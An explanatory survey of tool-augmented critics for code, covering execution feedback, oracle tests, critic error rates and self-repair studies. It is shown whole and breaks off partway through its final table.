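# Tool-augmented critics for code: how running programs and searching the web ground a model's critique

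## What a critic of code is and what tools add

In language model research, a critic is a model that judges an answer and says what is wrong with it. A critic of code receives a program and a description of what the program should do, and returns a critique, which can be a verdict (correct or faulty), an explanation of the fault, or both. Software teams use critics to review proposed changes before a person reads them. Coding assistants use them to choose among candidate programs, and AI laboratories use them to help the people who grade a model's answers during training. OpenAI built CriticGPT for this last purpose. When a model judges its own code without outside information, the result is a self-critique.

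A critic without tools has only the program's text, so whatever it claims about the program's behaviour is a prediction. With an interpreter, the critic can run the code and get execution feedback, which can include error messages, output values, test results, or the values of variables during the run. A search engine can fetch a library's documentation, and a file browser can open the rest of the repository. Grounding means basing a claim in a critique on such evidence from outside the model.

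A critic may have up to three jobs: detection (deciding whether the code is wrong), explanation (saying why), and repair (fixing it). Papers do not always distinguish them, but success at one does not guarantee success at another. A test suite that only prints "failed" detects a fault without explaining it, and a model that rewrites a function from scratch may repair it without having found the mistake.

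Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, similarly divided the task for mathematics and science questions into verifying an answer, locating the first wrong step and correcting it. They tested eight open models of 3 to 120 billion parameters. Their method has the model write one reasoning step at a time and restart from the last sound one. It raised accuracy by 20–40% when an answer key identified which of the models' answers were wrong. Without the key, the method still produced a net gain, but rival methods could spoil more right answers than they fixed wrong ones. Much of the difficulty in these experiments was in detecting which answers were wrong.

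### A median function, read and then run

Suppose that someone asks for a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and a model writes this:

```python
def median(numbers):
    ordered = sorted(numbers)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
```

The function sorts the list, halves its length (dropping any remainder) and returns the element at that position. Python counts positions from zero, so for three numbers the function correctly returns the middle one, at position 1. For four numbers it returns the element at position 2, the upper of the two middle elements, but the median is usually defined as the mean of both.

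A critic may well spot this without any tool. The mistake is common, and a competent model can point out that the function returns the upper middle element for lists of even length when it should return the average of the middle two. But the model could also write that the function runs past the end of such lists, or that it fails on unsorted input. Both of these claims are false but can sound as confident as the true one, so a reader who has only the critique must work through the code to find out which claim is true.

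When run on [1, 2, 3, 4], the function returns 3, with no crash or error message. This refutes the claim about running past the end of the list and confirms the behaviour that the accurate critique described. But the output doesn't show that 3 is wrong. To see that, the critic needs the expected value, 2.5, which has to come from somewhere other than the run.

An oracle is a source of the correct expected result, such as a person who knows what a median is, a trusted second implementation, or a test that compares the function's output with 2.5. Oracle tests are tests whose expected outputs are known to be right. A model can also write tests, but it may get the expected output wrong. If its test expected 3 here, the faulty function would pass and appear correct.

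Crashes seem to be an exception, since specifications rarely require one, but they still need careful interpretation. The function above stops with an error on an empty list, and the Python documentation's *statistics* page also specifies an error for empty data, though of a different type.

That page can also supply the missing expected value. It describes Python's own median function as using the "mean of middle two" method and gives 4.0 as the median of [1, 3, 5, 7]. The function above returns 5 for that list. A critic with a search tool and an interpreter can therefore cite an input, the output it observed, and a published convention that the output breaks. A witness is an input, test or script whose run demonstrates a claimed bug, and either of these four-element lists would serve as one. The list [1, 2, 3] would not, because the function handles it correctly, and that correct result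 would not show the critic whether the function works on other inputs.

The Python documentation also describes median_low, for people who want the median to be an actual member of the data, which returns 3 for [1, 3, 5, 7]. Its counterpart, median_high, returns the larger of the two middle values, as the supposedly faulty function does, so the same three lines are correct under another specification. A critic can find these conventions by searching, but the original request determines which one applies, and a vague request may not make that clear.

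Running code shows how it behaves, but judging whether that behaviour is correct also requires an oracle. Execution can still help a good deal with the other two jobs. Printing the computed position explains the fault by showing that the function reads one element instead of the two the definition requires. After a repair, a second run can check that [1, 2, 3, 4] now gives 2.5 and that lists of odd length still work.

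### Counting a critic's errors

A critic can be wrong in two directions. A false alarm is correct code that it judges faulty, and a missed bug is faulty code that it judges correct. Take an invented critic that reads 100 programs, 40 of them faulty:

| | Judged faulty | Judged correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty programs | 30 | 10 (missed bugs) | 40 |
| Correct programs | 18 (false alarms) | 42 | 60 |

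Precision is the share of reported bugs that are real, here 30 of 48, or 62.5%. Recall is the share of real bugs that the critic reports, here 30 of 40, or 75%. The critic also raises a false alarm on 30% of the correct programs.

Precision depends on how common bugs are, and benchmark scores tend to obscure this. If the same critic reviews 1,000 programs of which only 100 are faulty, and its error rates don't change, it reports 75 real bugs and 270 false ones, so its precision drops to about 22%. Recall alone is also an unreliable guide, since a critic that flagged every program as faulty would reach 100%.

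### What critics get wrong without tools

Researchers have doubted self-critique since the early chatbots. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review their answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.9% correct to 74.7% and GPT-4 from 95.5% to 89.0%. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, a single round of review cut GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 38.1%. GPT-4-Turbo stayed below its starting accuracy with all three wordings of the review request that they tried.

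Earlier papers had reported gains from much the same procedure. Huang and colleagues attributed the difference to the answer key, which those experiments had used to stop the loop as soon as the answer was right. With the key, GPT-3.5 rose to 84.3% on the mathematics problems and 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. Some of that rise requires no insight, because a model that learns its choice was wrong can just pick another option. Without the key, GPT-3.5 was more likely to change a right mathematics answer to a wrong one than the reverse. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their reasoning was correct.

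Those models are long out of date, and the tasks did not involve programming. Huang and colleagues were more hopeful about code. They called the code executor "the perfect verifier" when a problem description makes the intended behaviour clear, for instance through unit tests. This condition again requires an oracle, like the 2.5 in the median example.

#### Over-correction

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, March 2026) measured both kinds of error in critics that read code without running it. Jin and Chen took more than 700 small Python tasks from the benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP, which consist of short functions with written descriptions, and QuixBugs, a small set of classic algorithms with known defects. They paired a correct solution with a buggy one for each task, which made over 1,400 programs. The critics were GPT-4o, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1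 8B and Mistral Small 3.1 24B.

Each critic worked under three prompting modes. The simplest gave it the requirement and the code and asked whether the code met the requirement, yes or no. The second also asked for a short explanation. The full mode asked for both and told the critic to supply corrected code if its answer was no. Jin and Chen call a rejected correct program a "false negative", while other papers call it a false positive; the table uses "false alarm". Each cell gives the false-alarm rate, then the missed-bug rate, both in percent.

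| Critic and benchmark | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval | 26.2 / 2.4 | 58.5 / 0.0 | 73.2 / 0.0 |
| GPT-4o, MBPP | 35.9 / 3.7 | 74.1 / 0.0 | 87.9 / near 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, HumanEval | 26.2 / 2.4 | 34.1 / 1.2 | 36.0 / 0.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, MBPP | 58.5 / 6.6 | 55.7 / 6.9 | 62.3 / 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, HumanEval | 25.6 / 8.5 | 23.2 / 7.3 | 34.1 / 5.5 |
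| Gemini 2.0 Flash, MBPP | 34.7 / 10.3 | 35.1 / 11.1 | 39.6 / 7.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HumanEval | 57.3 / 17.1 | 86.6 / 6.7 | 84.1 / 6.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MBPP | 74.7 / 3.6 | 91.9 / 0.4 | 88.2 / 1.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.1, HumanEval | 35.9 / 6.7 | 31.1 / 14.6 | 48.8 / 4.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.1, MBPP | 60.9 / 5.3 | 47.8 / 7.1 | 74.3 / 4.3 |

Even with the plainest prompt, which asked only for a verdict, every critic rejected at least a quarter of the correct programs. The full prompt led to a higher false-alarm rate than the verdict-only prompt for all five models on all three benchmarks. Adding only a request for an explanation had mixed effects, and for Mistral it reduced false alarms but let more bugs through. Missed bugs were most common on QuixBugs, where Mistral accepted 40% of the faulty programs under the verdict-only prompt.

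The full prompt mostly made missed bugs rarer, but it also raised many more false alarms. On MBPP, GPT-4o's missed bugs fell from 19 to almost none, while its false alarms grew from 184 to 451. These counts and rates imply about 513 faulty and 513 correct programs, so its precision fell from roughly 73% to 53%, close to the 50% it would have scored by calling every program faulty.

Jin and Chen think the more careful-looking prompt has this effect because a critic that must justify and patch a fault tends to assume there is one. The prompt makes the critic more likely to reject any code, so it accepts less faulty code but rejects more correct code, without judging much better. The critics' reasons fit this account. In 48.2% of 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code, they claimed that the algorithm was wrong or lacked a step, often without giving a concrete counterexample. They invented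 a requirement in another 14.1%, alleged a boundary mistake (such as "less than" for "less than or equal") in 13.2% and misread the specification in 11.7%. They rarely complained about style or speed.

The template puts the yes-or-no answer first and requires an explanation and a fix only after a "no". A model that follows this order gives its verdict before it writes any explanation, so its written reasoning cannot have caused a wrong verdict. More likely, the demand for a fix in the prompt already suggests that the code has a fault. If so, the result does not carry over directly to critics that reason at length before they answer. Jin and Chen also used only one wording for each mode, and they concede that a fuller prompt may imply a stricter standard of review.

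The exact rates may not be reliable either. An earlier study, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025), found that GPT-4o accepted only 52.4% of the correct HumanEval solutions under the verdict-only prompt. This is a false-alarm rate of 47.6%, against 26.2% in the March 2026 study for a model of the same name on the same benchmark. The effect still went in the same direction, with acceptance falling to 11.0% under the full prompt. Jin and Chen also found that GPT-4o's acceptance rose to 85.4% when the prompt had it describe what the code should do, separately describe what it does, and then compare the two. But that experiment contained only correct programs, so a critic that approved everything would have scored 100%.

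#### Right verdicts with wrong explanations

When a critic rightly rejects faulty code, its explanation can still point to the wrong cause. Jin and Chen checked this for the buggy programs that the critics had caught, using GPT-4o to compare each explanation with the known fault. The critics identified the right symptom in 91–100% of cases, but this is easy when the symptom is usually "incorrect output". They identified the right type of bug far less often, from 38% of the time (Gemini on QuixBugs) to 75% (Claude on MBPP). In one example, a function that counts digits had a loop that stopped at 12 when it should have stopped at 0. The critic correctly predicted wrong results but blamed missing digit-counting logic, so a programmer who followed its explanation would start rewriting code that works.

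Security research has the same problem. According to *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026), models often judge correctly whether code is vulnerable while contradicting themselves in their reasoning. When a second language model audited that reasoning in free form, it missed the errors in 86.8% of the records where mechanical step-by-step checks had found some. It is therefore doubtful that adding another critic that also works from text would fix the problem.

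#### Critics that are too lenient

Language models do not always over-correct. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 500 verification tasks in C, with the right answers taken from a competition for formal verification tools. Each task named a precise property, such as that the program always terminates, and half of the programs violated theirs. The models tended to accept violations rather than reject properties that held. All of them confirmed more than 84% of the properties that held, but four caught fewer than half of the violations.

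The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly judged 98.3% of the sound programs and 92.0% of the faulty ones, so a strong recent critic can do well from the text alone. But it did worse on longer programs, catching only 77.7% of the violations in those of 101–200 lines. A model-assisted analysis of 1,069 missed violations found that in 44% the critic had overlooked the edge case that triggers the bug. In another 27% it had noticed the bug and then explained it away.

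For example, one test program subtracts 2 from an unsigned integer until the value reaches zero. If the starting value is odd, the number jumps from 1 to the top of its range and the loop never ends. Mistral Large 3 identified the jump but still concluded that the sequence must reach zero.

Part of the contrast with Jin and Chen's results probably comes from how the question is worded. A critic can read obligations into a loose English requirement that it doesn't state, but has little chance to do so with a formal property. To refute a formal property, the critic has to find a specific input that violates it, which is hard to do by reading the code.

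Models that judge their own code can be too strict or too lenient, and one experiment found both. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had two open models write programs and then judge them with a one-word answer. The models' balanced accuracy was between 57% and 74%. This measure averages the acceptance rate on correct programs and the rejection rate on faulty ones, so guessing scores 50%. On the contest problems of LiveCodeBench, 80.4% of gpt-oss-20b's programs passed their tests, but the model accepted only 44.6% of them. On BigCodeBench, whose tasks call software libraries, 40.2% of Qwen3-Coder-30B's programs passed and it accepted 71.7%. The one-word format held gpt-oss-20b back somewhat, because it is a reasoning model and couldn't reason before answering.

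#### Running the disputed code

Jin and Chen also tried a filter that checked a critic's rejections by running code. Whenever a critic rejected a program and proposed a fix, the filter ran both the original and the fix on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o had written from the task description. If the original passed and the fix either behaved identically or broke something, the filter overturned the rejection. If the original failed and the fix passed, it upheld the rejection. If both failed, the filter went back to the benchmark's tests alone and had the critic judge again, for up to two rounds.

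Averaged over the five models, the false-alarm rate under the full prompt fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. Missed-bug rates rose by at most 2.5 percentage points.

These gains are large, but most of them may come from the oracle. The benchmark's tests include correct expected outputs, and on these tasks passing them is nearly the definition of correct. The filter was therefore close to checking programs against an answer key, much like the stopping rule in the experiments that Huang and colleagues criticised. On QuixBugs, where the tests are often shallow, the filter cleared some faulty programs because they passed. Someone reviewing new code often has no such test suite and has to get the expected values from the request, documentation or tests written for the review.

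## CRITIC: checking answers with a search engine and an interpreter

The idea of a critic that uses tools goes back to *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023). In this method, a language model checks its own answer with a search engine or a Python interpreter, writes a critique based on what the tool returned, and then revises the answer. CRITIC works on one answer at a time, while later judges use the same two tools to choose between two answers.

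CRITIC needs no training. Its prompt contains a few worked examples, which the model imitates on a new question. Most of the experiments used ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) and an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, in early 2023, so the scores are dated. The comparison with the tool removed is still useful because it separates the benefit of the tool from the benefit of a second attempt.

### The verify-then-correct loop

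1. The model answers the question. For a factual question it reasons in steps and ends with a short answer. For an arithmetic word problem it writes a Python program that stores the result in a variable named "answer".
2. The model sends a query to the search engine, or the interpreter runs the program.
3. The model writes a critique that includes the tool's output.
4. The model writes a new answer, with the question, the old answer and the critique in front of it.
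5. The loop returns to step 2 with the new answer.

In the general algorithm, the model picks a suitable tool each time, and the loop ends as soon as the model judges the answer satisfactory in a critique. Gou and colleagues simplified this in their experiments by fixing the tool for each task in advance and stopping when the answer had stayed the same for two corrections in a row, or after three rounds for factual questions and four for programs.

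Under this stopping rule, an answer can be revised even after a favourable critique. In the first worked example of the programming prompt, the critique describes every line of a payroll program as correct but still offers "a better solution". A model that follows this example will rewrite programs it has just judged correct.

#### What the search engine returned

To critique an answer to a factual question, the model first checks whether the answer is plausible, mostly by checking that it is the right kind of thing, such as a name for a "who" question. It then checks the facts with up to seven searches for the question and the proposed answer. For each search, the software opens the top web page and extracts at most 400 characters, guided by Google's snippet. The model judges the answer from these excerpts, each a few sentences long.

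One question was who the chief fire officer of Hertfordshire is, and the model answered Darryl Keen. A search to check that claim returned a page that described him as retired and gave July 2021 as the end of his time in the post. The model searched again, found that Alex Woodman had taken over in September 2021, and revised its answer to give both names with their dates. The revised answer was better but scored lower because the dataset's reference answer was still Keen.

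#### What the interpreter returned

The interpreter gave the critic two lines of text. One held the error message, or "Done" if the program had finished, and the other held the value of "answer". The critic received no test results or intermediate values.

In one example, one party venue charges $200 plus $5 a guest for food, and a second charges $25 a guest with food included. The question is how many guests make the costs equal. The model's first program crashed. Its second divided 200 by 25 + 5 and returned 6.66667. The critique was that the number of guests must be a whole number, and the third program divided 200 by 25 − 5 and returned 10, which is correct.

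The tool helped here by revealing first a crash and then an impossible value. But the critique never identified the program's mistake, which was adding the food cost instead of subtracting it. Rounding 6.66667 up to 7 would have addressed the critic's objection, but the answer would still have been wrong.

### The same loop without the tool

Gou and colleagues reran the loop without the tool. For factual questions, they kept the prompt unchanged and let the model write the "evidence" itself. For programs, they deleted the two lines of interpreter output from the prompt. They describe this as the only change, so the loop presumably still ran each program to check whether its result had changed.

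The factual questions came from three datasets, 500 from each. AmbigNQ and TriviaQA mostly test general knowledge, while HotpotQA requires the model to combine several facts. Their scores are F1, which measures the word overlap between an answer and the reference answer on a scale of 0 to 100. The GSM8K score is the percentage of 1,319 mathematics problems solved. In the last column, the loop had the tool and revised only the answers that an answer key marked as wrong.

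| Model and dataset | First answer | Revised without tool | Revised with tool | With tool, wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, AmbigNQ | 64.3 | 67.3 | 74.9 | 79.9 |
| ChatGPT, TriviaQA | 79.2 | 79.9 | 81.7 | 86.6 |
| ChatGPT, HotpotQA | 42.8 | 46.1 | 52.9 | 56.9 |
| text-davinci-003, AmbigNQ | 58.6 | 58.3 | 64.9 | 71.8 |
| text-davinci-003, TriviaQA | 74.5 | 74.7 | 80.6 | 83.7 |
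| text-davinci-003, HotpotQA | 46.1 | 46.1 | 50.5 | 54.5 |
| ChatGPT, GSM8K | 72.5 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 83.9 |
| text-davinci-003, GSM8K | 70.1 | 68.3 | 72.2 | 77.4 |

Revising answers with search raised ChatGPT's score by 10.6 points on AmbigNQ and 10.1 on HotpotQA, compared with 3.0 and 3.3 without search. For text-davinci-003, revision without search produced no gain. The version without search was a weak baseline, though, because its prompt led the model to invent search results and treat them as evidence. A critic told that it had no search engine might have done better.

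On GSM8K the picture is different. ChatGPT gained 5.7 points with the interpreter's output and 4.5 without it, so about four fifths of the improvement came from revision alone. The remaining 1.2 points are about 16 problems, and because the model sampled its revisions at random, a second run could have produced a different gap. The older model needed the output more, since it lost 1.8 points without it and gained 2.1 with it. (The gain is 1.1 in an appendix table of the paper, which has 71.2 in place of 72.2.)

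#### Detection and its failures

Gou and colleagues also measured detection separately on the factual questions by asking ChatGPT, after its critique, how likely the answer was to be correct. On HotpotQA, its verdicts were right 76.5% of the time with search. A standard method where the model rates its own answer without search reached 54.0%, and approving every answer would have scored 40.9%. On TriviaQA, where most first answers were right, the critic with search scored 88.2%, barely above the 86.4% for approving everything. The method without search used a different prompt, so search may not explain the whole difference.

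The model sometimes misjudged an answer even when the search returned good evidence. One question asked for the city of the athletic conference that the Tennessee Volunteers football team belongs to. The model correctly answered Birmingham, and the search returned a page that placed the conference's headquarters in Birmingham, Alabama. The model repeated this in its critique but then rejected the answer as a response to a different question. It revised the answer to Knoxville, where the team's university is.

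In a manual analysis of 100 HotpotQA cases, invented or misread facts made up 36% of the failures before correction and 7% after it. In another 10% of the failures after correction, the correction loop had changed a right answer to a wrong one. In 49% of the failures after correction, the revised answer was acceptable, and the reference answer was ambiguous, wrong or out of date. The F1 scores therefore understate how well the critic with search did.

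### Why the interpreter added so little

ChatGPT's first programs gave a wrong answer to 363 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems. Gou and colleagues sorted these errors by type and counted how many remained after correction with the interpreter's output. The last column is calculated from their counts.

| Type of error | Wrong at first | Still wrong | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning, plausible result | 281 | 206 | 75 |
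| Unreasonable result, such as a negative count | 61 | 26 | 35 |
| Syntax error | 17 | 11 | 6 |
| Runtime error | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| All | 363 | 246 | 117 |

Only 21 of the 363 programs failed with an error message, and repairing all of them would have raised the score by 1.6 points. Another 61 returned visibly unreasonable results, and the critic repaired more than half of these. The other 77% ran normally and returned a believable number. The critic had no tests or expected value to compare that number with, so the output gave no sign of an error.

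For example, in one problem, 20% of 20 dance students take contemporary dance, 25% of the remainder take jazz, and the rest take hip-hop. The program had to find the percentage taking hip-hop. It subtracted both percentages from 100 and returned 55, but the right answer is 60, because the 25% applies only to the students not taking contemporary dance. The model wrote a critique that noted 55 is between 0 and 100, went through the code line by line and called it correct. It then wrote "a better solution", as usual, and the new program returned 60.

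This is a missed bug followed by a successful repair, and it fits the totals in the table. Of the 117 repairs, 75 were of programs whose output looked reasonable, where the interpreter could help least. Many of these repairs probably came from rereading the problem or making a new attempt, which the model could also do without the interpreter.

A GSM8K program takes no input and computes a single number, so running it again produces the same number. The critic can't try a simpler input, as it could with the median function, so it has to solve the problem itself to detect that 55 is wrong. Gou and colleagues say that an interpreter can serve much like a calculator in these tasks. Because the programs are worked solutions to word problems, the results are weak evidence of how a critic would do with general software, where it could run a function on many inputs.

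The interpreter helped most before the critique began. ChatGPT solved 29.6% of the problems when it answered directly and 72.5% when it wrote a program for the interpreter to run, though some of that gain comes from setting out the steps.

### Knowing which answers are wrong

ChatGPT's GSM8K score in the loop rose from 78.2% to 83.9% when an answer key served as an oracle, used only to identify wrong answers so that revisions were limited to those. The key added 5.7 points, compared with 1.2 from the interpreter's output.

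More than half of this gain comes from leaving correct programs alone. Without the key, the loop repaired 117 wrong answers but made 41 right ones wrong, which lowered its score by 3.1 points. The rest comes from additional repairs, since a score of 83.9% implies that about 150 wrong answers became right, probably because the key also stops the loop from changing a repaired answer again in the next round. Gou and colleagues reported the scores with the key separately from their main ones, which avoids the problem that Huang and colleagues found in earlier papers.

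Besides having trouble detecting wrong answers, ChatGPT often could not correct them when told they were wrong. Even with the answer key to identify errors, a tool, and up to four rounds of correction, about 210 of the 363 wrong answers stayed wrong.

Gou and colleagues also quote results for Self-Refine, a method in which a model critiques and revises its own work without tools. On GSM8K, Self-Refine lowered the score of Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, from 71.3% to 26.7%. When an answer key was used to limit revision to wrong answers, the score rose to 76.2%. The key made a difference of almost 50 points because, without it, Codex had changed many correct programs into incorrect ones.

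An answer key can also be used to test whether the critique's content matters or whether any retry would do. For the factual questions, Gou and colleagues compared their loop with a method that wrote several new answers from scratch and used the key to keep the best one. Judged by exact matches with the reference, the loop was ahead by an average of 3.3 points for ChatGPT and 4.5 for text-davinci-003. They take this as evidence that critiques guide the revision as well as flagging errors. But with Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta, the two methods were about equal for the 70-billion-parameter version, and the fresh attempts were ahead by 3.5 points for the 13-billion version. They did not report this comparison for programs.

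### How crucial is external feedback?

Gou and colleagues conclude that feedback from tools is crucial for models to improve their answers consistently. Their evidence is good for factual questions. A web page can supply a fact that the model lacks and cannot get by reasoning again, such as who holds an office.

The claim is too strong for programs. ChatGPT improved on GSM8K almost as much without the interpreter's output as with it. On SVAMP, another set of arithmetic word problems, text-davinci-003 lost 3.3 points both with and without the tool. So the interpreter's output wasn't needed for an improvement and didn't guarantee one. The Llama 2 models gained up to 16 points on word problems about tables, but there was no run without the tool for comparison, and the GSM8K result suggests the interpreter may not account for all of that gain.

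The clearest success was on a third task, continuing a piece of text without writing anything offensive. The tool was Perspective API, a Google service that scores text for toxicity. The chance that at least one of 25 ChatGPT continuations would be toxic fell from 19.2% to 4.0% with the tool, and rose to 22.3% when the model did its own scoring. But Perspective API also graded the final texts, so the critic's feedback came from the same service that judged the results, an advantage that neither Google search nor the interpreter could give.

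Later tests on newer models don't settle the matter. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared eleven correction methods in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, using about 100 questions per dataset and averaging scores over several models. CRITIC raised accuracy on CommonSenseQA from 80.0% to 81.8% but lowered it on GSM8K from 86.5% to 77.5%. They did not test CRITIC without its tool, so the drop could come from the tool or from unnecessary rewriting.

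Reflexion, in which a model writes notes on its failed attempts before trying again, scored 89.9% on GSM8K with tools and 67.6% without them. This supports Gou and colleagues, although Tie and colleagues point out that Reflexion was designed for use with tools, so losing them may hurt it more than usual. Self-Refine, also without tools, scored 91.7%, higher than any of the tool-based methods on the same problems. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) likewise argues that revision without outside feedback may work differently across tasks.

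HumanEval was the only programming benchmark in the comparison by Tie and colleagues. The models solved 72.7% of the tasks at the first attempt. The best tool-free method raised this to 77.0%, and the best method with outside resources, which looks up evidence and edits the answer to match, raised it to 77.4%. With about 100 tasks, the gap between the two methods is less than one task per model.

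## Self-repair after failed tests: knowing why code is wrong

Unlike the GSM8K word problems, many programming tasks come with oracle tests. A program that fails one is wrong, so the model doesn't have to detect the error itself. It still has to work out why the program failed, unless it finds a fix by chance.

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, studied this second step. Self-repair means that a model debugs its own failed program. Their procedure has four stages:

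1. The model writes one or more programs for a task.
2. The software runs the programs on the task's tests and stops if one passes them all. Otherwise it collects an error message for each program, which contains either a crash report or a failing input with the actual and expected outputs.
3. A critic reads the task, the program and the error message, and writes a short explanation of the fault.
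4. The model uses all of this to write one or more repaired programs, and the software tests them.

The explanation can be wrong even when the critic is given a failing test. In one task, a program had to name the winner of an election, defined as the candidate with more votes than anyone else. The program instead required more than half of all votes. In the failing test, the leader had 4 of 11 votes, so the program declared a runoff. GPT-4's explanation was that the program should also accept exactly half of the votes, but the program would still fail the test with that change.

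### Repair against fresh attempts

Since a repair is also a second attempt, Olausson and colleagues compared it with drawing the same number of new programs from scratch.

Suppose a model solves a task in 30% of its attempts and can repair a failed program 20% of the time. Writing one program and repairing it if it fails succeeds with probability 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.44, which is 14 points higher than a single attempt. Writing two fresh programs succeeds with probability 1 − 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.51, so after a failure the model does better to write a new program than to attempt a repair. Repairs would have to work 30% of the time to do as well as fresh programs.

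The experiments compared ten initial programs and one repair of each, 20 programs in total, with 20 fresh programs. An approach solved a task if any of its programs passed the tests. Counting programs leaves out the explanations the model also had to write, but Olausson and colleagues found the same overall trends when they counted all the text it generated.

In the first experiment, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 13-billion-parameter version of Code Llama, an open model from Meta, each explained and repaired their own programs. The tasks came from HumanEval and from 300 problems in APPS, a collection of contest and interview problems. For GPT-4 on APPS, ten programs with one repair each had 1.05 times the pass rate of 20 fresh programs. Two programs with ten repairs each had 0.97 times the pass rate of 22 fresh ones.

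GPT-4's largest relative gain from self-repair on APPS was 8%. GPT-3.5 gained only slightly on APPS, and only when it started from many programs, although its gain reached 34% on the hardest problems. On HumanEval, Code Llama gained up to 10% and GPT-3.5 up to 3%. Starting from more programs helped more than repairing the same program repeatedly, probably because it raised the chance that one of them was nearly right.

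### Better explanations of the same failures

Olausson and colleagues suspected that poor explanations of why code failed were limiting repair. In their second experiment, a stronger model wrote the explanations and the weaker model wrote the repairs. On HumanEval, 9.1% of Code Llama's repairs passed with its own explanations, 20.1% with GPT-3.5's and 39.3% with GPT-4's. On APPS, GPT-3.5's rate rose from 4.7% to 11.5% with explanations from GPT-4. In every pairing they tested, repair with the better explanations also beat generating an equal number of new programs with the weaker model. However, a stronger model can often solve the task itself, so its explanations may have included part of the solution.

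In the third experiment, 15 graduate students and one professional machine learning engineer explained GPT-4's mistakes in 40 failed programs from 20 APPS tasks; 14 of those tasks were introductory. Participants wrote two explanations for each program, and GPT-4 wrote another two. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs from each explanation. The table shows the percentage of repairs that passed.

| Difficulty | GPT-4's explanations | Participants' explanations |
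|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6 | 62.2 |
| Interview | 19.3 | 45.7 |
| Competition | 3.7 | 14.7 |
| All | 33.3 | 52.6 |

Replacing GPT-4's explanations with human ones increased the number of successful repairs from 666 to 1,052 out of 2,000, a factor of 1.58. GPT-4 and the participants both had the failing test, so the difference comes from the explanations. Of GPT-4's 80 explanations, 32 were obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of the participants' 80. Only two of the human explanations contained code or pseudocode that the model could have copied.

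For individual programs, often either all of the repairs worked or none did. GPT-4's explanations led to no working repair for 16 of the 40 programs, while the participants' explanations led to at least one for seven of those 16. For one introductory program, all 50 repairs based on human explanations worked, and none of the 50 based on GPT-4's did.

The participants had some advantages, since they could run the code in a debugger, search online and read GPT-4's explanations before writing their own. Olausson and colleagues did not record how long the participants took, so the experiment measures how much a good explanation helps but not how much time it takes to write.

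### What kind of feedback helps

Every critic in those experiments had the failing test, so the experiments don't show how much the test itself contributes. In *FeedbackEval*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds of feedback on 572 faulty Python programs. They introduced or collected most of the faults themselves, but 178 came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues. CoderEval consists of functions from real projects. The table shows the percentage of programs repaired in one attempt, averaged over GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4 and Qwen2.5.

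| Feedback | HumanEval | CoderEval | SWE-bench Verified | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare notice that the code is wrong | 79.6 | 36.1 | 43.5 | 53.1 |
| Messages from a static analyser | 81.4 | 31.2 | 34.9 | 49.2 |
| Failing tests | 85.9 | 40.4 | 47.6 | 57.9 |
| Explanation, critic without the solution | 72.1 | 30.9 | 43.4 | 48.8 |
| Explanation, critic with the solution | 89.0 | 41.1 | 58.4 | 62.9 |
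| All of these except the explanation without the solution | 90.7 | 43.7 | 56.4 | 63.6 |

Showing the model the failing tests raised the mean by 4.8 points over the bare notice of failure, while an explanation from a critic without the solution lowered it by 4.3. In one example, the code passed one argument too many to a function. The test's error message identified the mismatch, and the model removed the extra argument. The critic without the solution made several suggestions about encryption keys, and the model added error handling but did not fix the call.

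GPT-4o-mini wrote both kinds of explanation, so the gap between them comes from access to the solution. A stronger critic might do better without seeing the solution. A critic that sees it can describe the fix, so its results are closer to an upper limit than to what a realistic reviewer would achieve. Its explanations beat failing tests by 10.8 points on the real GitHub issues, but by only 0.7 on CoderEval.

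Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair*, reran part of an earlier version of this benchmark with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Feedback from failing tests again scored highest, 3 to 4 points above the bare notice. But when GPT-4o-mini repaired 50 Java functions with logical errors, the two kinds of feedback did not differ significantly. The Java tests only checked whether a condition was true, so their output may have added little beyond the fact that the code had failed.

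An explanation can also build on a tool's output. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) found that models tended to repair more security faults when GPT-4o had explained an analyser's message than when they received the message alone.

### When the failed program gets in the way

All of these methods show the model its failed program. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, tested whether small models would do better without seeing it. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, had up to eight retries on 378 tasks from MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

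| Added to the task on each retry | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Failed program and a bare notice | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Failed program and test output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
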